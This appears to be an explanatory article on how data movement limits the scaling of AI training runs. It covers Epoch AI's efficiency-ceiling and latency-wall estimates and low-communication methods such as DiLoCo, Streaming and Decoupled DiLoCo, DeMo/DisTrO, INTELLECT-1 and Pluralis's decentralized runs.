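# Low-communication and multi-data-center training as ways around data movement limits on AI scaling

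## Why training moves so much data, and where Epoch puts the limits

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model on groups of chips that exchange data rarely, or in small amounts. Multi-data-center training spreads a single run over several sites. Both respond to the volume of data that chips exchange during training. A large language model takes far too much arithmetic for one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), which must constantly exchange results. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed around 16,000 GPUs for about two months.

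Those figures come from *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a 2024 article by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It estimates how much further clusters could grow before moving data took longer than computing with it. The article concludes that a three-month run on the hardware of the time would start to use its chips inefficiently beyond about 2e28 FLOP (the efficiency ceiling) and could not finish at all beyond about 2e31 FLOP (the latency wall). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 2e28 is a 2 followed by 28 zeros.

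### What the chips send each other

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), forward through the model's layers to get predictions. They then work backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. The next step needs the updated parameters, so it can't begin until the update is finished.

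Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, the paper behind Epoch's article, count four ways to divide this work.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes a different share of the batch. The replicas run independently until the end of the step, when they average their gradients so that they all make the same update. This exchange happens only once per step, but it is large, because with many replicas each one has to receive about two numbers for every parameter in the model.

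In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its intermediate results (activations) to the next. These messages are fairly small, but the last chip has nothing to do until the earlier ones finish. To reduce this idle time, engineers split the batch into microbatches and feed them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, increasing the number of microbatches from eight to 64 cuts idle time from 47% to 10%.

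Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrices inside a layer across chips. Each chip computes only part of a result, and the chips must combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications, many times in a single training step. Developers have therefore kept it on very fast connections such as NVLink, which Nvidia uses to join neighboring GPUs.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts"). A router picks one or a few experts for each token. If the experts are on different chips, the token's activations must be sent to the chosen experts and then onward in every layer that has experts.

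Large runs combine these methods because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the amounts of communication only add. Falcon-180B, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, which multiply to 4,096 GPUs. Data parallelism is the easiest of the four to spread across distant sites, since it needs only one exchange per step.

### A 10-billion-parameter example

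Even a single exchange of gradients between sites can take too long. Suppose two sites each hold a replica of a 10-billion-parameter model and store gradients at 16 bits per parameter. Each site has to send its 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) of gradients once, which takes 16 seconds over a 10 Gbit/s link.

The computing in each step takes much less time, an estimated 0.8 seconds or so for a model of this size, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a Google study (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). If computing and data transfer don't overlap, each step lasts 16.8 seconds and the chips are busy for about 5% of it. Training that needs a month of computing would then take 21 months.

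The bottleneck here is bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, hardly matters yet, because light takes only about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber. Even a few thousand kilometers add only hundredths of a second.

One of four remedies is to synchronize less often, as in DiLoCo, where replicas train separately for many steps before combining their changes. If the two sites exchanged data every 100 steps, they would spend 80 seconds computing for every 16 seconds sending.

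Another approach is to send fewer bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the two main techniques. Quantization writes each number in the gradient with less precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 would cut the example's transfer to 4 seconds. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection. Both throw away information, so developers often add error feedback, in which each site stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent, and includes it in later messages.

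The remaining two remedies are to overlap communication with computation, by sending finished parts of the gradient while the chips work on the rest, and to build higher-bandwidth links, such as dedicated fiber between sites. Overlap alone barely helps in the example, because sending takes 16 seconds and computing takes only 0.8. With a 200 Gbit/s link, sending would also take 0.8 seconds, and perfect overlap would keep it from adding any time. Charles and colleagues get similar numbers from a simulation, in which ordinary data parallelism needs about 105 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing half the time and about 222 Gbit/s to keep them computing 95% of the time.

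These last two remedies can leave the mathematics of training unchanged. The others change what the model learns from, at least slightly, so researchers have to test whether it still learns equally well.

### The efficiency ceiling

Links inside a data center are far faster than 10 Gbit/s, but they too limit a big enough run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a run among a given number of GPUs and picks the quickest. It then looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They set the limit at the point where utilization (the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that does useful work) drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For Nvidia's H100 and a dense model (one without experts), that happens at 2e28 FLOP.

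The reason lies in the matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices of side d takes about 2d³ operations but requires reading and writing only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four, so smaller multiplications need more data for each operation. An H100 can do roughly 300 of these operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time when the matrices are about 900 on a side. With much smaller matrices, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data.

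As training runs grow, the work is split into smaller pieces. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. A model ten times larger therefore needs ten times the data and 100 times the arithmetic, so it needs 100 times the chips to finish in the same three months. But a batch of the same size contains only ten times as much arithmetic as before, so each chip gets a tenth of the work per step. Pipelining makes the pieces smaller still, because even an efficient schedule needs about twice as many microbatches as stages.

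The paper turns this into a formula for dense models:

T = (1/960) × [(batch ÷ layers) × (chip speed × training time) ÷ smallest efficient piece]²

T counts multiply-and-add operations, each counted as two FLOP. For a server of eight H100s, the smallest operation that keeps the hardware busy applies a block of about 26,400 by 26,400 parameters to 591 tokens at a time. With 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers, the formula gives 2e28 FLOP, the same as the full simulation.

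The A100 has a slightly higher ceiling, 3e28, although it is older, because arithmetic speed increased more than connection speed from the A100 to the H100. Because the formula includes a square, modest errors in the inputs become large errors in the answer, and Epoch trusts the formula only to within an order of magnitude or two.

A developer can exceed this ceiling by buying more chips and getting less computation from each. When Epoch published the estimate, the largest known run was around 5e25 FLOP, and growth of four to five times a year would have reached the ceiling in about three years. By October 2025, the largest was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5e26 FLOP based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, or about a fortieth of the ceiling.

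### The latency wall

Spending more money does not help with the latency wall, because the wall comes from steps that have to happen one after another.

A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, that makes 20N/B steps, so each step can last at most

(training time × B) ÷ 20N.

Each step also has a minimum length. Epoch assumes two matrix multiplications per layer, once on the way forward and once on the way back, with an exchange between chips after each. That is four delays per layer, or 4 × layers × latency in total. The minimum has to fit inside the maximum, which gives

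N ≤ (training time × B) ÷ (80 × layers × latency).

For a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has a little under 400 trillion parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2e31 FLOP and nearly two billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each.

About half of the 9 microseconds was measured. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication, and they allowed about the same again for the network. These delays mattered little in 2024, when a typical multiplication in a large run took 1 to 10 milliseconds. They limit training only when the work is split into very small pieces. At that point adding chips doesn't speed up training, because the chips spend their time waiting for the previous result.

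In a broader 2024 report on whether scaling could last until 2030, Epoch AI put the limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. This range provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. The report allowed nine months of training and batches that start at 60 million tokens, which raises the limit, but it also assumed much slower exchanges, at 290 to 440 microseconds per layer instead of 36, which lowers it.

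### Larger batches and shallower models

Both limits assume H100-era hardware, a three-month run, 20 tokens per parameter and standard gradient descent, with every replica synchronized at every step. The estimates are generous because they rely on several simplifications, such as assuming that GPUs never fail and that tokens spread evenly among experts.

Better hardware would help, but the largest gain depends on lower latency, which has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. In the simulation, cutting all latencies by a factor of ten raises the efficiency ceiling for dense models from 2e28 to 1e29 FLOP. Connecting every GPU at NVLink speed instead raises it to 4e29, and doing both raises it to 5e31. Training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would also raise the ceiling, but Epoch AI dismisses this because the resulting model would be worse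 for the same amount of compute.

That leaves the batch size and the number of layers. Both limits are proportional to the square of the ratio of batch size to layers, so doubling the batch size with the same number of layers allows a training run four times larger.

The critical batch size limits useful batch size, because beyond it, adding more data to a step brings sharply smaller gains. A gradient from a few tokens is a noisy estimate of the best direction. More tokens make it more accurate, but at some point it is accurate enough. In a 2018 formula by McCandlish and colleagues, a step at the critical size makes half as much progress as one with an infinitely large batch. Quadrupling the batch raises that to 80%, so four times the data yields 1.6 times the progress.

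Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of parameters. They had no direct measurements at large scale, and derived the relationship from the idea that better models have noisier gradients. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* has since questioned whether gradient noise is a reliable guide to the critical batch size.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-Training?* (Zhang et al., 2024), which appeared within days of Epoch's article, measured the critical batch size directly and found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on the size of the model. The paper's scaling law, as Epoch quotes it, is B = 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Using this law in the simulator raises the efficiency ceiling from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP. This large increase is based on small experiments.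 Zhang and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and a 3e30 FLOP run at 20 tokens per parameter would involve a model more than 100,000 times larger than their largest.

Still, a later paper, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), also reports that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the data and hardly on the model. A more aggressive law from DeepSeek would raise the ceiling to 3e33, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call that rather optimistic.

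There is less evidence about shallower models. In the models DeepMind trained for its 2022 study, the number of layers grew roughly as N^0.27, which nearly cancels the assumed growth in batch size. The study did not test whether this was the best way to scale depth. If developers could hold depth constant while batches grew, the scaling limit would rise by many orders of magnitude, but Epoch AI considers larger batches a more likely way to raise it.

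Epoch did not restate or revise either limit in its October and December 2025 reports on decentralized training, but its view of batch sizes had changed a lot. In the October report, it used a newer law from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Cerebras to extrapolate a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 had already used batches of up to 63 million tokens. The hypothetical run comes to 5e28 FLOP, which is above the 2024 efficiency ceiling. But Epoch assumed that coordination inside each data center, the source of that ceiling, was already solved.

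## Synchronizing less often: DiLoCo and its successors

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. They adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, each using data that stays on the device.

### How DiLoCo works

In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), all M replicas start each round with the same parameters, θ_start. Each replica then takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. These are ordinary training steps with AdamW, the most widely used optimizer for language models. The replicas exchange nothing during these steps, so their parameters drift apart.

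After H steps, each replica subtracts its new parameters, θ_m, from the ones it started with, and the replicas average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

This average is the "outer gradient". It does the job of a gradient, although it sums up H steps of training instead of one. A second optimizer, Nesterov momentum, uses it to take the outer step:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_start − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

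Here v is a running total of past outer gradients, μ controls how slowly older ones decay, and η is the outer learning rate. All replicas start the next round from θ_new.

Suppose two replicas start with some parameter at 1.00 and end the round at 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is 0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. With the common settings η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the first outer step goes further, to about 0.89. If later rounds move the parameter in the same direction, the steps get longer. These larger steps matter, because simple averaging performed poorly in the 2023 experiments, as did Adam as the outer optimizer.

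The savings are easy to work out for the earlier 10-billion-parameter example, where a step takes 0.8 seconds to compute and an exchange takes 16 seconds. If the chips wait during each exchange, the share of time they spend computing is

(H × 0.8) ÷ (H × 0.8 + 16).

Synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) instead of every step (H = 1) raises the share of time spent computing from 5% to about 83%, so a month of computing would take about 36 days.

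### The 2023 result

The original experiment used 8 replicas of a 150-million-parameter model and H = 500. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, the model trained for 64,000 steps with DiLoCo, so the replicas synchronized only 128 times. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Data parallelism with the same compute and data reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often.

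Training a single replica for eight times as many steps, with the same total computing, did better than data parallelism. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore traded some quality for speed, as large batches do.

Douillard and colleagues also found that raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Later work on larger models has been less encouraging. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with 8 replicas. Perplexity was 17.53 with data parallelism, 18.65 with DiLoCo at H = 100, 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. The runs lasted only about 19,000 steps, so H = 1,000 allowed only 19 outer steps, which probably explains part of the increase. Most of the later experiments use an H between 24 and 100. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained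 over the internet, used H = 100.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo cuts total traffic but not peak traffic. With H = 100, the link in the example carries nothing for 80 seconds, then carries all 20 gigabytes while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to fix this.

One approach was to send the model in fragments of three layers, each on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still synchronizes once every 100 steps, so the total data sent stays the same. But a 24-layer model sends only an eighth of its layers at a time, which cuts the peak amount sent at once by a factor of eight.

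Another was to keep training during the exchange. A replica sends its fragment and carries on. When the average arrives, one or more steps later, the replica takes the outer step for that fragment and blends the result with its own newer version. The delay does little harm: in tests on a 500-million-parameter model, loss rose by less than 0.2% with delays of up to 10 steps. (Loss is the prediction error that training tries to reduce, and perplexity is its exponential.)

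The last change was to send each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so that every value becomes plus or minus a power of two. The replicas still sum the values at 32-bit precision. The 4-bit format cuts both peak and total traffic, and it had no visible effect on quality. Sparsification did clearly worse in the same tests.

In the 10-billion-parameter example, a full exchange at 4 bits per parameter is 40 gigabits. Sending this evenly over the 80 seconds of computing between synchronizations requires 0.5 Gbit/s, 1/400 of the 200 Gbit/s that data parallelism needs. Synchronizing less often cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 100, and the lower precision cuts it by another factor of four.

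Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two replicas, using both data parallelism and Streaming DiLoCo. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo about 11, and both ended with a loss of 2.45. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Streaming DiLoCo scored 54.2% and data parallelism 53.9%. The researchers estimate that over a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 6.75 hours if communication took no time.

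DiLoCo needs more memory than data parallelism with Adam. It stores five numbers per parameter instead of three, because it also keeps the last synchronized parameters and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo needs these extra numbers for only one fragment of the model at a time, so the rest can sit in ordinary computer memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this adds about 2% to the memory needed on the accelerators.

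### Hiding a whole round of communication

With a slow enough link, even a few steps are too short to hide an exchange. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, let the exchange take a whole round of H steps. The simplest method, applying each outer gradient one round late, raised the loss of a 500-million-parameter model from 2.67 to 3.01. In their "eager" version, each replica averages its own latest change, which it already has, with the other replicas' changes from the round before.

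In simulation, this lets a 100-billion-parameter model train with 0.4 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 1.4 Gbit/s for Streaming DiLoCo with a one-step delay and about 470 Gbit/s for data parallelism. The model gets slightly worse. A 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.69 after 25 billion tokens, compared with 2.66 with the one-step delay, and the gap narrowed to 0.01 after 250 billion tokens.

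Factored Gossip DiLoCo avoids using old changes. In its fastest version, each replica takes the outer step with only its own change and starts the next round at once, while the replicas average the results in the background. At the end of that round, each replica applies its newest change to the average. Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that this raises the share of time spent computing from 53% to 100% for their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 Mbit/s links. Perplexity after 30 billion tokens rose from 15.52 to 15.91, compared with 14.85 for data parallelism. Data parallelism would leave the chips idle 99% of the time on links this slow, so the loss of quality may well be worth it.

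### Do larger models lose more?

Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so it matters whether DiLoCo's penalty grows or shrinks with model size. Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using either data parallelism or DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight replicas. They set H = 30 and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

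Every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of replicas. This is a stricter test than the 2023 comparison of replica counts, in which adding replicas also added data and computing. The table shows the difference in loss between DiLoCo and data parallelism.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
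| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Two replicas beat data parallelism at both of the largest sizes, with losses of 2.220 against 2.224 at 4 billion parameters and 2.086 against 2.090 at 10 billion. Four replicas did not, at 2.230 and 2.096. (Charles and colleagues list these last two gaps as 0.18% and 0.29%, but the 4-billion losses they print are 0.27% apart.)

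The fitted curves had predicted that four replicas would have about 0.35% lower loss than data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, but their loss was 0.29% higher. The curves have the form loss = A × N^α, where N is the number of parameters. For data parallelism, A is 18.129 and α is −0.0953, and for four replicas they are 19.762 and −0.0992. The four-replica curve starts higher but falls faster, and the two cross near 4 billion parameters.

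Four replicas could still catch up. The curves are so nearly parallel that changing one exponent by 0.0001 moves the crossing point by more than a billion parameters, and the settings for the two largest models were predicted rather than tuned. But the steady improvement up to 2.4 billion parameters did not continue, so it is risky to assume the penalty disappears in much larger models.

With a single replica, DiLoCo is data parallelism with an occasional outer step and saves no communication, yet it matched the two-replica loss of 2.086 at 10 billion parameters. The two-replica advantage therefore seems to come from the extra momentum, which a developer with one large data center could use too.

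Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism. Training therefore needs fewer sequential steps, which also matters for the latency wall. In addition, larger models suffered less from a longer synchronization interval, at least up to H = 300. Koneputugodage and colleagues saw the opposite. In their study, H = 1,000 did little harm at 160 million parameters but much more at 600 million and above. The two studies differ in tuning as well as in the range of H. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with H and adjusted it each time, while Koneputugodage and colleagues left it at 0.7 in their main runs.

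### The cost of many replicas

At every size in the table, more replicas meant a higher loss. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that training with eight replicas instead of one takes 1.5 times the compute to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 replicas would need about six times the compute of a centralized run.

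Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, and it rests on data from at most eight replicas. It could be too pessimistic, since the penalty at eight replicas shrank from 3.9% to 1.1% as models grew. But the few results with 16 replicas are not reassuring. In the runs by Koneputugodage and colleagues, DiLoCo's perplexity was 6% higher than data parallelism's with eight replicas and 16% higher with 16, at the same total batch size.

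A plausible reason is that, with a fixed total batch, adding replicas leaves each one a smaller share, so its gradients are noisier. The replicas' changes also point in nearly unrelated directions, and the average of M unrelated changes of equal length is only about 1/√M as long as each one. Google's newest version of DiLoCo therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which helped considerably with 16 replicas.

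### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the versions of DiLoCo described so far, every replica must take part in each synchronization, so one slow or broken replica can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its replicas, called learners, train at their own speeds and never wait for one another. A central synchronizer running on ordinary processors keeps the shared copy of the model.

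The model is split into 24 fragments, and one is due for synchronization at each step. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. It then collects the fragment from the learners that are ready and averages the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. It takes the outer step and sends the result back while the learners keep training. The synchronizer leaves out learners that have failed. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current model from a working learner before rejoining.

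The quorum can be as small as one, but then the synchronizer may proceed with hardly any input. To prevent this, it also waits for a short grace window, using time left over before the learners need the result. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest even before random delays were added. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, goodput, the share of cluster time that goes to useful training steps, was 84%. A quorum of one raised goodput to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace window, goodput stayed at 100% and the score recovered to 37.0.

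Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives a bandwidth requirement of 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. Part of the difference comes from compression, because Decoupled DiLoCo sends 4-bit numbers in the simulation. With 16-bit numbers it would need 3.3 Gbit/s, still 60 times less than data parallelism.

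In real training runs with eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo models performed about as well as those trained with data parallelism. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size compared, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and data parallelism 67.8. On image benchmarks, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes tested. More training may close that gap, since a 2-billion-parameter Decoupled DiLoCo model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored higher than its data-parallel counterpart on both text and images. However, benchmark scores are noisy and might not reveal a difference in loss as small as the 1.1% that Charles and colleagues measured with eight replicas.

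The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the learners in one data center, because each exchange fit within one step of computing. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning such a run with data parallelism would have arranged for more bandwidth first.

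The announcement also highlights a goodput of 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 27% for data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so a chip fails somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. The 27% is for a system in which every failure stops the whole run. An elastic system, which drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, reaches 58%. The elastic system is the fairer baseline, since Google had already described one in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. The advantage is also smaller in a smaller cluster. With 150,000 chips, Douillard, Rush and colleagues get 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for elastic data parallelism.

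## Training over the internet: compressed updates, split models and the compute gap

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo between its data centers, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. A home internet connection uploads at around 60 Mbit/s. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years. Several startups train models over the public internet anyway, some on computers that anyone can contribute.

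### DisTrO and DeMo

In August 2024, the startup Nous Research announced DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), a family of optimizers that reduce the amount of data sent in each exchange rather than the number of exchanges. Nous did not explain the method then. A few months later, *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) described a related optimizer, Decoupled Momentum. The project's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms, calls DeMo the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO".

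With DeMo, the replicas don't average their gradients. Each one adds its own gradient, G, to its own momentum, M, a running total of past gradients:

M ← β × M + G

The replica then cuts M into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, the method JPEG uses to compress images. This rewrites each block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns of different frequencies. The replica sends only the k largest components and subtracts some or all of what it sent from M. The remainder stays in the momentum and builds up until it is large enough to send. All replicas average the components they receive, reverse the transform and make the same update.

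The transform helps because each wave pattern covers a whole block. Without it, each message would change only a few parameters, which worked less well in tests. Removing the subtraction led the replicas to keep sending nearly the same components, and training got worse.

DeMo's replicas have identical parameters after every step, unlike DiLoCo's, but they have to communicate at every step. For a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, DiLoCo with H = 100 sends 2.4 gigabytes once every 100 steps, or 24 megabytes per step on average. DeMo with k = 8 sends 28 megabytes per step. The average volumes are similar, but DeMo needs 100 times as many exchanges. In a test with eight replicas of a 300-million-parameter model, DeMo reached a lower perplexity than DiLoCo at similar compression.

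The peer-reviewed version of *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GPU sends up to 85 times less data than with data parallelism. That figure comes from the 300-million-parameter model with k = 8, which sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637 and scored slightly higher on three benchmarks. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the paper highlights a 44-fold saving with k = 16. Both models trained on 100 billion tokens. However, the data-parallel runs used recommended learning rates. In a shorter test at 300 million parameters with a thoroughly tuned AdamW baseline, DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of steps.

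The savings are smaller for downloads, because each replica must receive the components chosen by all the others, and that amount grows with the number of replicas. In DeMo with k = 32 and eight replicas, each replica sends 128 times fewer numbers but receives only 16 times fewer. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers. DeMo also required the whole model to fit on one chip. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by splitting each replica across the chips at one site.

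Nous had made much larger claims in 2024. The abstract of *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) claims a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude" in communication between GPUs, but the report's one full experiment achieved a reduction of 857 times, just under three orders of magnitude. That experiment trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens with 32 GPUs and reached a lower loss than AdamW (2.373 against 2.449). For pre-training, the report cites reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times only from preliminary tests, and it gives 10,000 times only for fine-tuning. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* nevertheless gave the 10,000 figure for pre-training.

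DisTrO's 857-fold reduction depends on a generous comparison. In the baseline, each GPU receives 74.4 gigabytes per step, which is exactly 31 copies of a 2.4-gigabyte gradient, one from every other GPU. Standard data parallelism needs only about two numbers per parameter, or 4.8 gigabytes, which is about 55 times DisTrO's 87 megabytes. Downloading those 87 megabytes on a 100 Mbit/s home connection would take 7 seconds per step, while a whole step in the experiment took less than 3.

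Nous Research has since used DisTrO to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model on 24 nodes in data centers linked by the internet. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the communication added no time and that the model beat a centrally trained version on a set of benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method works for fine-tuning, but weaker evidence for pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already works.

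### INTELLECT-1

The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo for its first large run, INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 6e22 FLOP. *OpenDiLoCo*, an earlier replication, had trained a model across two continents but reported that DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently in short runs. INTELLECT-1 was much longer.

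*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run in which 30 contributors supplied servers with eight H100s each. Up to 14 servers ran at once, in five countries on three continents, each holding a full copy of the model. The servers trained separately for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then exchanged their weight changes. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step, and sending 8 bits per number instead of the usual 32, cut traffic by a factor of 400.

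The exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread across the world. The chips therefore spent 96% of their time computing in the US setup and 83% in the global one. They used 43% of their arithmetic capacity without communication and 36% in the global setup.

Unreliable links and servers also caused problems. Fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring their speed and changing the order in which servers passed data along. When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. Losing four of 12 servers at once disturbed training enough that the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

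The finished model was roughly as good as centrally trained models from early 2023. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 35.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B, both of which were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag it scored 72.3%, below both. Prime Intellect did not train the same model centrally, so these scores can't be used to separate the effect of DiLoCo from differences in data. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

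### Splitting one model between machines

DiLoCo and DeMo need a full copy of the model at every site, which rules out most people's hardware once models get large. Pipeline parallelism avoids this, but the machines must then exchange activations for every microbatch.

Splitting a model across machines gets easier as models grow. For each token, a machine sends the next machine one list of numbers, whose length equals the model's width. The computing within a layer grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, which leaves twice as much time to send each number.

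Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues built a system on this principle in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023). Several machines hold copies of each group of layers, and SWARM forms temporary, random pipelines through them, so work can go around a machine that fails. On cheap GPUs with less than 200 Mbit/s of network bandwidth, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters shared across layers. Without sharing, the model would have had about 13 billion parameters.

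Compression is harder here than with gradients, because an error in one layer's activations carries into every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), from the startup Pluralis, addresses this by restricting activations to a small subspace during training, so that a machine can describe a list of 4,096 numbers with, say, 41 coordinates. This cut traffic by up to 100 times. Models with billions of parameters trained over 80 Mbit/s links as well as they did over 100 Gbit/s links.

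Pluralis then opened its runs to the public. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, which it says used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, and then, in 2026, an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, took part in the second run over 40 days. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized H100 cluster, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. The comparison with a centralized run makes this stronger evidence than INTELLECT-1's benchmark scores, although the Pluralis run was smaller than INTELLECT-1, at about 2.6e22 FLOP.

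### Reinforcement learning

Slow links matter less in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the work is generating the attempts. A machine that generates them occasionally needs a fresh copy of the model, but it sends back only text, which is far smaller than gradients. In asynchronous versions, the machine can keep working with a copy that is two to five steps old while the new one downloads.

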